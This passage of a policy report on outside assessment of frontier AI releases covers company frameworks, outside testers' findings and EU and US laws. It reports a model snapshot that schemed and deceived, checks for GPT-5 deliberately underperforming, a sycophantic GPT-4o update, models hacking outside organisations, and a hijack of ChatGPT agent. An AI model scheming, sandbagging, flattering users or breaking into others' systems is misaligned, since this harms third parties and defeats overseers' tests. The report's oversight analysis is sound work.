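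The study appeared before Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in force since July, as current. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk report is adequate and whether to go ahead with the plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board. The board and the Trust need to approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway.

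The policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and if the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes that threshold as a very high bar. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review in other cases and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic 2026). According to thezvi, the Trust had not requested a review of the August report. METR reviewed parts of that report anyway, so Anthropic has done more than this part of its policy requires.

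The timing limits what a required review can do. Executives approve the report before the review begins. The reviewers receive it within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their comments can arrive 37 days after the board has the report. Anthropic says it will usually seek some outside feedback before the executives decide, and that it wants to move towards finishing the full external review before the board's review. Risk reports also appear every three to six months rather than with each release.

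Reviewers may publish their criticism as long as they leave out confidential details. They cannot block a release, and the policy does not require Anthropic to respond to them, so their findings are only advisory. Anthropic also promises that a third party will check about once a year whether it followed its own procedures. The third party could find that Anthropic had skipped a step, as Larch's auditor did with 6 of 46 updates, but it would not judge whether a release was wise.

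The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also kept the release decision inside the company. A staff group made recommendations, the leadership decided, and a board committee could reverse the decision. OpenAI promised outside tests if it judged that a release warranted them and suitable testers were available.

### Did the finding change the release?

A system card may list an outside test, then a fix, then a launch, but this order does not show that the test had any influence, since the developer might have made the same fix without it. Better evidence would be a statement from the developer that it changed something because of the finding, together with a retest.

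In spring 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic against deploying Claude Opus 4, even internally. Apollo had tested an early snapshot of the model and found that it schemed and deceived at high rates. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card. It attributed the behavior to the snapshot being too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up, and said that later training had largely fixed this before the release on 22 May.

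Anthropic did not release that snapshot, so in a narrow sense it followed Apollo's advice. But its own testers had found a similar problem, and it would probably have trained an early snapshot further anyway. Its evidence that the fix worked came from its own tests of later versions. Apollo's warning may have led Anthropic to treat the problem as more urgent, but nothing published shows that the release would have gone differently without it. A second round of tests by Apollo would have made the case for release much stronger.

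It is easier to trace how government testers influenced ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and acts for its user. In September 2025, two months after the launch, OpenAI said that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found two security flaws in it. CAISI combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and posed as the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

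CAISI's findings led to a fix, but they came after the product's release and so could not have affected the decision to launch. UK AISI attacked the product's safeguards against biological misuse and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports. OpenAI responded to some of them by changing its software, retraining its filters or enforcing its rules differently. Its September account does not make clear which of these changes had to be in place before launch.

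OpenAI released GPT-5 six days after METR delivered its preliminary results, but how much those results influenced the decision is unknown. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) reports that an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. OpenAI's cooperation therefore improved the assessment. But because METR's conclusions were reassuring, the release does not show whether OpenAI would have acted on worrying ones. Outsiders would know more about how much the assessment mattered if OpenAI had said before testing began which results would delay the launch.

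OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite a warning. In an account published a week after the release, it wrote that its formal tests had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression, so it relied on the test and trial results. It began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it and called the launch the wrong decision.

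These testers were part of OpenAI's own process, so this was not external validation, but an outside assessor with only a vague impression would probably have had no more success. OpenAI later promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative. In effect, this made acceptable behaviour a condition of release, where such findings had previously been only advice, although OpenAI still judges for itself whether a model meets the condition.

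Findings can also change a developer's argument without affecting the release. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case on automated research in May, it published a second version of the review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. By then, Claude Opus 4.6 had been on sale for three months.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes an essay of 30 November 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. That autumn, the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because it had found that its classifiers against misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it tested further and strengthened its monitoring.

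The quoted passages don't credit any outside assessor. METR, SecureBio and Accenture had evaluators inside the company, so one of them may have contributed, but their presence is not evidence that they did.

Press reports also confused a pause in releases with a delay in training. Johnson describes a six-week delay to a release, but according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, it was the start of training for Anthropic's next model that was delayed by six weeks. Amodei gave no length for the pause in releases in the passage Johnson quotes. The training delay was mainly to give the company time to protect its model weights and improve its alignment work.

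Anthropic deserves credit for stopping a launch over its own finding. But outsiders cannot check whether it resumes the launch at the right time unless they know what standard the classifiers must meet. The company could publish that standard and have an outside team attack the improved classifiers before the release.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make later models more capable. Most serious assessments take longer than two weeks, but a finding made during the wait could still affect whether Anthropic uses the model this way.

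### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

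1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

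The fourth layer matters most for release decisions, because it gives assessors a route around the managers who want to launch. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that received such warnings directly could at least have demanded an explanation.

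The committee must see that problems are fixed, which goes further than giving advice. But the published accounts of the accord describe no requirement to delay a release until the problems are fixed, no deadline, and no requirement that the committee publish its reasons. Directors also have a duty to the company, which may lose money if it delays a release.

The external assessor's task is narrow as well. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the assessor checks whether controls are "operating as intended". Larch's £100 refund cap could operate as intended while customers persuaded the agent to give £90 refunds that it was forbidden to give. An assessor should also be able to report that a control is too weak for its purpose.

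Trump called the accord morally binding, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Basu, Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start". A company that ignored its external assessor would break a public promise and could lose some trust, but it would face no penalty under the accord.

### The argument for binding findings

Under the accord and the frameworks above, the developer can still release a system after an adverse outside finding. The argument for taking away that freedom has four premises:

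1. Some flaws in AI systems could seriously harm people who had no say in the release.
2. The developer would bear only part of that harm, so it will sometimes gain from a release that is bad for everyone together.
3. Outside assessors can detect some of these flaws reliably enough to improve the decision.
4. Advice and a duty to answer will not always stop such a release.

If all four are true, finding a flaw of this kind should delay the release until the developer fixes it or someone other than the developer accepts the risk.

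The first premise is hard to dispute after the incidents of summer 2026, in which models under test attacked organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. The second follows from the earlier example if the developer pays for only 7 of the 100 in damage. After an alarm, a release is then worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 7, or +0.2, to the developer, but −37 when everyone's losses are included. A developer that considers only its own gains and losses would release the model. Lawsuits and a damaged reputation can raise its share of the cost, but no company could pay for a catastrophe.

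The third premise is the weakest. It holds for flaws that a tester can demonstrate, such as a way past the filters that block help with a biological weapon. It is much less certain for a judgement that a model has no hidden bad goals, because passing the tests is weak evidence of that and experts disagree about methods. The case for making findings binding is therefore stronger for demonstrated failures than for overall verdicts on risk.

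The GPT-4o update supports the fourth premise because it shows that a developer can overrule a correct warning in good faith. Anthropic's pause is evidence against it, since no outsider forced the pause. But a voluntary pause depends on the same executives making the same choice next time, perhaps with a competitor about to launch.

#### Delay

Lotz reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Delay also hurts users, who have to wait for a better and possibly safer product.

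In the example, however, a test whose result the developer follows would still be better than an untested launch unless waiting cut the value of a sound release from 5 to about 1.75 or less. Investors may also be more patient than developers fear. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its pause, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

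Competition is a more serious problem than the wait. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore declines to make a commitment to its strictest recommendations that would hold regardless of what others do. This is a good objection to one company binding itself alone, but it supports a rule that binds all developers. Anthropic similarly writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all the relevant frontier developers.

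#### Scarce assessors

The Frontier Model Forum points out that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards. If a release had to wait for an assessor, the delay could block a model that nobody had decided to ban.

Suppose six qualified teams can each complete ten full assessments a year, for a total of 60. If five developers each make eight major releases a year, and every release needs two assessments by specialists in different fields, the developers need 80. Requiring assessments only for the 12 releases closest to a severe threshold would reduce that to 24 and leave the teams time for retests.

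The rule also has to cover cases where no assessor is available. Developers would have a reason to book late if release were then allowed automatically, but an automatic ban would penalize those that had booked in good time. For most dangers, limiting release to a small group of vetted customers would be a sensible compromise, though not for a model that might try to escape control.

#### False alarms

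An assessor who can stop a launch will sometimes block one that should go ahead. The earlier calculation suggests accepting such errors where a flaw would be disastrous, even if most alarms are false, and treating findings about minor flaws as advice only. Findings should not all carry the same force just because they came from outside.

Developers will want a right of appeal, and an obvious one is a second test by another team, with the release going ahead if that test is clean. In the example this makes matters worse. If the two tests err independently, almost every sound system gets through, but so do 36% of flawed ones instead of 20%:

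0.96 × 0.9975 × 5 − 0.04 × 0.36 × 100 ≈ 3.35

That is less than the 3.76 from acting on the first test's result. The second team should investigate why the first test raised an alarm. If Tarn's 14 forbidden refunds turn out to be a fault in its counting script, Larch can go ahead with the release. If the transcripts show real payments, a clean second test does not disprove them.

#### Blurred responsibility

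The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessment can complement a developer's internal safety processes but does not replace them, because the developer's staff know its systems best. Once an assessor can stop a launch, managers may start to treat the lack of an objection as permission. After an accident, the developer could blame the assessor, and the assessor could reply that it had tested only what it was asked to test. Assessors who feared blame might also block any launch that looked even slightly doubtful.

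Giving an assessor the power to hold a release for failing a stated criterion, but not to approve one, can prevent much of this. Tarn would then report that version 4.0 gave way 14 times against a limit of five, and the release would wait. If a retest found two failures, which is within the limit, Tarn would report that result without approving the release. Larch's product manager would still have to sign the release and take responsibility for it.

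## What the law requires, and who may stop a release

Larch's promise to hold a release after a failed test binds it only because Larch chose to make it. A law can bind developers that would never agree, and according to Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits. Laws on outside assessment can demand quite different things, though. Take version 4.0 of Larch's agent, which gave way 14 times when the limit was five:

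- **Duty to disclose.** Larch must publish whether an outsider tested the agent. It can write "nobody did" and launch.
- **Duty to be assessed.** Larch must have an assessor such as Tarn test the agent. It can read the bad result and launch anyway.
- **Duty to obtain permission.** Larch cannot launch until an authority, or an assessor with official powers, agrees.

A government may also have the power to stop a release that it did not have to approve. Larch could then launch its agent without asking, and officials could later order the company to withdraw it. The difference from a permission rule matters most when officials are slow, because the agent stays on sale until they act instead of being kept off the market.

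Most current laws on frontier models require companies only to disclose information or to be assessed. These laws would not cover Larch, which trains no large model, but they could cover the AI company that supplies its model.

### Europe's code for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks such as large-scale cyberattacks, and report serious incidents. The requirement that an outsider do the evaluating comes not from the Act but from the 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only a small number of providers. A provider that does not sign the code must show in another way that it complies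 with the Act. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

Signatories must have qualified outside evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model. The evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the developer, have experience with the risk in question, and maintain good security. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions without express permission. Otherwise, it could train its next model on them.

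Under one of the code's two exceptions, a developer needs no outside evaluator if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different danger, score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and have no known feature that would materially increase the risk. The reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025. This seems to prevent a developer from comparing each exempt model with the previous exempt one, which would let small differences add up to a large one.

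The other exception applies when a developer searches early and still finds no qualified evaluator. The developer may then go ahead, but must account for the extra uncertainty when judging whether the risk is acceptable. The code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days.

Suppose a developer without an evaluator wants to release a model on Monday 1 March 2027. It opens a call for evaluators on 4 January and closes it on 29 January. An evaluator who starts on 1 February and takes the 20 business days that the code considers appropriate for most tests will finish on Friday 26 February. That leaves the developer one weekend to fix whatever the evaluator found, so it should have opened the call in the autumn.

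By launch day, the developer must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain why the developer considers the risk acceptable and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision to go ahead. System cards often leave out the evaluators' influence. The report must also name foreseeable conditions under which the developer's justification would no longer hold, in other words its validity conditions.

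The AI Office may let a developer that acts in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, which in this example means 22 March. The interim version must contain the justification but can omit the test results and the evaluators' reports. The public could have been using the model for three weeks before the AI Office read the external evaluators' findings.

The developer must update the report if something materially undermines the report's justification, such as a serious incident, new tools or a better testing method. If a planned change triggers an update, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. The AI Office sees these reports unredacted unless national security law requires redactions, while the public gets at most a summary.

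These are good rules for getting evidence to a regulator, but they have two important gaps. The code requires "adequate" access for evaluators without settling what that means for a particular model. And once the developer has sent its report, it can release the model without anyone else's approval.

### What the Commission can do after a launch

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's powers. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

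The agent incidents of summer 2026 may be the first big test of these powers. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

The companies may have a defence in the Act's exemption for research. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) mentions lawyers who argue that the exemption covers such tests. The main model in the Hugging Face incident, for example, was only a research prototype. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could do little about a prototype that had broken into another company's systems, even though it could recall a product that had harmed nobody. The exemption is hard to defend for tests that reach strangers'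 computers, though it makes sense for experiments that stay inside a laboratory.

### European products that need a certificate

The AI Act does require something close to permission for a few high-risk systems. Providers of face-recognition software, for example, must have it assessed by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for this work, unless they fully apply the EU's agreed technical standards. An AI safety component in a medical device or a machine falls under the rules for that product, which often require assessment by a notified body too. If the notified body refuses a certificate, the provider cannot legally sell the system in the EU.

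This lets a private assessor block a release. It works for these products because the assessor is judging a defined product with a stated purpose, increasingly against written standards. Most other uses on the Act's high-risk list need only the provider's own assessment.

Under the Act, these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for uses on the list and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states then backed new dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

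### Illinois requires a yearly audit

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, calls it the only American AI law that requires a third-party audit. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the Act covers large developers, meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but audits become compulsory on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

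The version that the state senate passed, published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains detailed rules for these audits:

| Subject | Rule in the senate's version |
|---|---|
| Choice and payment | The developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result |
| Access | The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist that auditors read them on its premises and take no notes |
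| Report | The auditor states whether the developer has substantially complied, describes material deviations, assesses internal controls and discloses conflicts of interest |
| Publication | Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Retention | The developer keeps the full report for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years |

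The payment rules would stop a developer from offering Tarn a bonus for a clean report, but the developer could still hire a more lenient firm the next year, because Illinois lets developers choose their assessors. The Federation of American Scientists complains that safety claims about AI rest on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they picked.

The publication rules also have a gap. The developer makes the redactions and must describe and justify them, but the auditor has no right to comment on them. State officials can ask to see the report, but the senate's version grants them access only "with redactions". *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay about New York's law, argues that confidentiality agreements should never keep an assessor's findings from a regulator. That is right, and it applies to Illinois too. Illinois could let the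 attorney general read the full report on the developer's premises, under the same security rules as the auditor, which would still keep it secret from competitors.

An audit under this law is also narrower than an assessment of a model's safety. It covers the developer's compliance with the Act, which mainly requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. Suppose one developer's framework promises not to release a model with dangerous hacking skills until outsiders have tried and failed to break its safeguards. Releasing the model before then would violate the law. But a developer whose framework says it "may consider additional safeguards" in such a case could release the same model and pass its audit.

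Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees the Act as part of a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work as intended. In the first developer's case this is a gain, because the law makes a voluntary promise binding. That developer could even make an outside finding a condition of release by writing this into its framework. But the law also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. The public can at least see when a developer weakens its wording, because the developer must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days.

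Even a strict audit would come too late to affect most releases. If an auditor examines the whole of 2028 and reports in March 2029, the public may learn in April that the developer skipped a required test in January 2028. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model.

#### How much a violation costs

Levi and colleagues report that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Failing to have the audit is a violation. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit at their second assurance level would cost $1 million or more, so the first fine for skipping an audit could be less than the price of a thorough audit.

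A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $3 million in about half an hour. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual revenue, would cost the same company $1.5 billion, or 500 times as much. The Illinois fines will deter developers mainly through embarrassment, unless the attorney general can count many separate violations.

The senate's version also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. The statement mainly lists names, addresses and owners, and nobody assesses the model, so the requirement is closer to registration than to a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus whatever the developer owes.

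Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before the law requires one. Holding it in 2027 would be a good choice, because a developer that found gaps in its records would still have time to start keeping the missing ones.

### California, New York and Virginia

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to disclose, with each new frontier model, the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

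According to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026), New York initially passed an audit requirement like the one in Illinois but dropped it from the final RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. An earlier version also barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as variations on one template. They differ in details such as the deadline for reporting a serious incident, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states.

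A common template makes compliance cheaper, since a company can use one set of documents in three states with small changes. Any weakness in the template, such as letting each company write its own safety rules, also appears in all three.

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two new California measures that deal with the assessors themselves. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for independent verification organisations, which are firms that check developers' safety claims. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. The Transparency Coalition campaigned for such laws and testified in favour of stronger auditing, so its optimism about them is to be expected.

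California's ban on unregistered auditors could keep out incompetent firms, but a broad definition of an audit might also cover a university group that tests a public model without being paid or invited. Such a group can be useful without registration because anyone can repeat its test. The state should require registration only from people who sell audits or whose reports satisfy a legal duty.

Virginia has not gone as far. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study whether the state should license verification organisations, and legislators may have a bill to consider early in 2027. DLA Piper cites the law as SB 384, probably because the two chambers passed matching bills.

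### How Washington has controlled releases without a licensing law

No federal law requires a frontier developer to get permission to release a model, but in June 2026 the federal government kept two models off the market for 19 days.

An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this is licensing in practice.

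That conclusion seems fair, because a developer that has just watched a competitor lose its two best products will find it hard to refuse a voluntary request. But export controls are poorly suited to this purpose. They exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign governments and companies, and they contain no test of whether a model is safe enough to release at home.

A government that can stop a release quickly may prevent a disaster that would otherwise be reported only afterwards in a yearly audit. But developers need to know which results would lead the government to act, and the public needs to be able to tell whether it is responding to a danger or a political quarrel. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information. While the criteria are secret, developers cannot fix problems in advance, and customers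 cannot conclude anything from the government allowing a model's release.

Three proposals in Congress would put such power on a legal footing. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that, as of 4 December, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed. They differ in how far they go:

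- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. It is the clearest example of a duty to obtain permission.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models do to third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

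DLA Piper describes a further draft, the "Great American AI Act", which has backers from both parties. Under it, the federal government would license and oversee verification organisations, and large developers would have to hire one, though they could choose which.

Under the Illinois senate's version of SB 315, a developer can satisfy the state's requirements by complying with future federal rules that the state recognises as equivalent. Those rules would have to include independent audits at least as strict in substance as the state's own.

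### The main regimes compared

| Regime | Who assesses | When | Who sees the result | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code for general-purpose models | The developer and outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Before release, with regular updates for the most capable models | The AI Office; the public gets at most a summary | Nobody beforehand; the Commission can have a model recalled |
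| EU high-risk systems that need a certificate | A notified body | Before sale | The provider and the authorities | The notified body |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor that the developer hires | Every year from 2028 | The public and state officials, with redactions | Nobody |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer, and outsiders if it wishes | With each new frontier model | The public, in summary | Nobody |
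| US executive order of June 2026 | The federal government | Up to 30 days before release | The federal government | Nobody under the order; the Commerce Department has used export controls |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | A new federal regulator | Before release | The regulator | The regulator |

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 adds outside assessment of a company's controls but gives nobody the legal power to stop a release.

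### Whether compulsory assessment could protect companies instead of people

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American nonprofit that works on digital rights, describes eight factors for effective assessment in its September 2026 article *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. CDT warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

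Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. If a law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, an employer can avoid an audit by having a manager look briefly at each ranking and claiming that the tool only assists. If a law requires auditors to check only whether a tool favours men over women, they will miss one that rejects everyone with a gap in their employment history.

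Vague terms make legal requirements easier to evade. *Assessing AI*, a CDT report (Bogen, 2025), observes that people use terms such as audit, red-teaming and assurance interchangeably. In a talk the same year, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen argued that this enables "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but ignores real risks. For example, Larch could satisfy a vaguely worded audit law by paying someone to confirm that it has a refund policy.

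Besides the wasted money, another objection is that a developer could present its clean audit in court after an accident as proof that it had taken reasonable care. As first drafted in 2025, California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a formal defence against some lawsuits. A company facing large claims might then gladly pay for a certificate, and assessors would compete by making certificates easier to get.

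The best reply is to keep assessment separate from legal immunity. The Illinois text does this reasonably well, because its duties do not relieve anyone of duties under other laws or limit existing remedies. A court could still treat the audit as evidence, but the injured person could answer that it covered only whether the company had followed its own framework. Legislators can also reduce box-ticking by stating what an assessment must find out. Bogen recommends clear goals, a suitable mix of methods, specific metrics and money for independent oversight. The Illinois text has a clear goal, but "substantially complied" is a poor metric, because two honest auditors could disagree about whether a company that skipped 6 of 46 tests meets it.

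A harder problem is that the law may demand more than assessors can deliver. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* notes that reliable tests are still very hard to build and that experts agree little on the main risks. The Illinois text requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few such standards exist for frontier AI. It makes sense to start with duties that auditors can check, such as a company's duty to run the tests it promised, rather than wait for perfect methods, because developers will release models in the meantime on weaker evidence.

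### Whether the rules favour large developers

A fixed cost weighs more on a small company. On Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates, a basic audit costing $600,000 would take 0.12% of annual revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 12% for one earning $5 million. Large developers also already have lawyers, compliance staff and relationships with the few qualified assessors. Particle News, a site that summarises news, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups worried about liability, standards and the effect on open-source work. The two companies may sincerely want audits, but their support would make as much sense if they expected the rules to burden their competitors more.

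Current laws largely meet the objection by exempting small companies or reducing their obligations. The Illinois audit applies only above $500 million in revenue, and the EU code lets smaller signatories write shorter reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. None of these laws requires the same audit of Larch as of OpenAI, though a rule that did would deserve the criticism.

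The revenue limit creates the opposite problem. A new company could raise $3 billion from investors and train a model as capable as the leaders' while having almost no sales. In Illinois, it would have to publish some information about the model and report serious incidents, but it would not need an audit, however dangerous the model was. Small companies with small models should stay exempt. For the most powerful models, legislators should base the audit requirement on the model's capabilities or the amount of computing used to build it, and help pay for the audit if the developer cannot afford it.

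## How to present the evidence to customers, regulators and the public

A shop owner thinking of buying Larch's agent, an insurer covering its mistakes and an official who could order it off the market all want to know how Tarn's test went. They need different amounts of detail because each has a different decision to make.

### What each reader has to decide

| Reader | Decision | Evidence needed | What Larch can keep back |
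|---|---|---|---|
| Shop owner | Whether to buy the agent, and with what limits | The exact version, what Tarn tested and left out, the failure rate, open faults | The wording of tricks that worked; other shops' data |
| Insurer | What to charge and what to exclude | The failure rate with its uncertainty, the largest possible refund, past losses, how many shops use the agent | The agent's code |
| Regulator | Whether to investigate, order a repair or stop sales | The full report, the records behind it, all incidents | Almost nothing, though officials may have to read some of it at Larch's office |
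| The public | Whom to believe | The conclusion, the main evidence, who paid, what is missing | Personal data, trade secrets, details that would help an attacker |

For buyers, Desai has a similar list, which also includes the assessor's identity and expertise.

Insurers need numbers more than other readers do. According to the Financial Times' *Big Four Firms Race to Develop Audits for AI Products* (2025), some insurers had begun to cover losses from faulty AI tools such as customer service chatbots. Suppose 2,000 customers a month press a shop's AI agent for a £100 refund that the shop's policy forbids, and the agent granted it in 2 of 1,000 test conversations. The shop's expected loss is £400 a month. But at 95% confidence, the long-run rate could be as high as 6.3 in 1,000, for a loss of about £1,260 a month. An insurer who saw only the first figure might charge a third of what the cover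 should cost. Insurers also need to know how many shops use the same agent, since one trick posted online could cause losses at all of them in the same week.

Members of the public usually can't check the evidence, but other experts can if the assessor publishes enough of it. Cotra argues that readers may have to trust an assessor not to lie, but should not have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. Outside scientists can use the published evidence to form their own view and spot a lenient assessor. Competitors can also copy safety methods that work, since they learn about each other's work mainly from publications. The report on the Hugging Face incident, which Cotra helped write, came with an appendix on methods but without the investigators' prompts or code.

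### One report in several versions

Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to other readers. They also want every report to follow a standard structure that covers its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations.

A short version can give fewer reasons than the full one, but it must not sound more confident. Anthropic's August risk report broke this rule: the public version said the speed-up of research was "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version said a higher figure was plausible. Tarn could prevent this at Larch by writing the summary itself or by publicly confirming that Larch's summary is fair. Each version should also list what it leaves out.

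A single verdict leaves out too much of a review. METR's March review of the sabotage argument for Claude Opus 4.6 has tables that rate each claim separately. For the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals, METR rated the information "sufficient", found "significant issues" with the reasoning and described its own agreement as "uncertain". METR also marked the objections that Anthropic had settled in private correspondence, so readers could tell that an answer existed but was not in Anthropic's report.

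### What the common documents attest

Sellers of AI products often show several certificates and reports side by side, although each answers a different question:

| Document | Who issues it | What it attests | What it would leave open about Larch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | The organisation has a system for managing AI that meets the standard | Whether the agent pays forbidden refunds |
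| SOC 2 report, type I | An accounting firm | The company's controls were suitably designed on a given date | Whether staff follow them |
| SOC 2 report, type II | An accounting firm | The controls were suitably designed and worked over a stated period | How the agent treats customers |
| AIUC-1 certificate | The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | An AI agent met a private standard that includes technical tests | How versions released between tests behave |
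| System card | The developer | The developer's own account of its tests and of outsiders' tests | Whether the outsiders would describe them the same way |
| Safety case | Usually the developer | An argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use | Whether the argument is sound, until someone outside reviews it |

#### ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2

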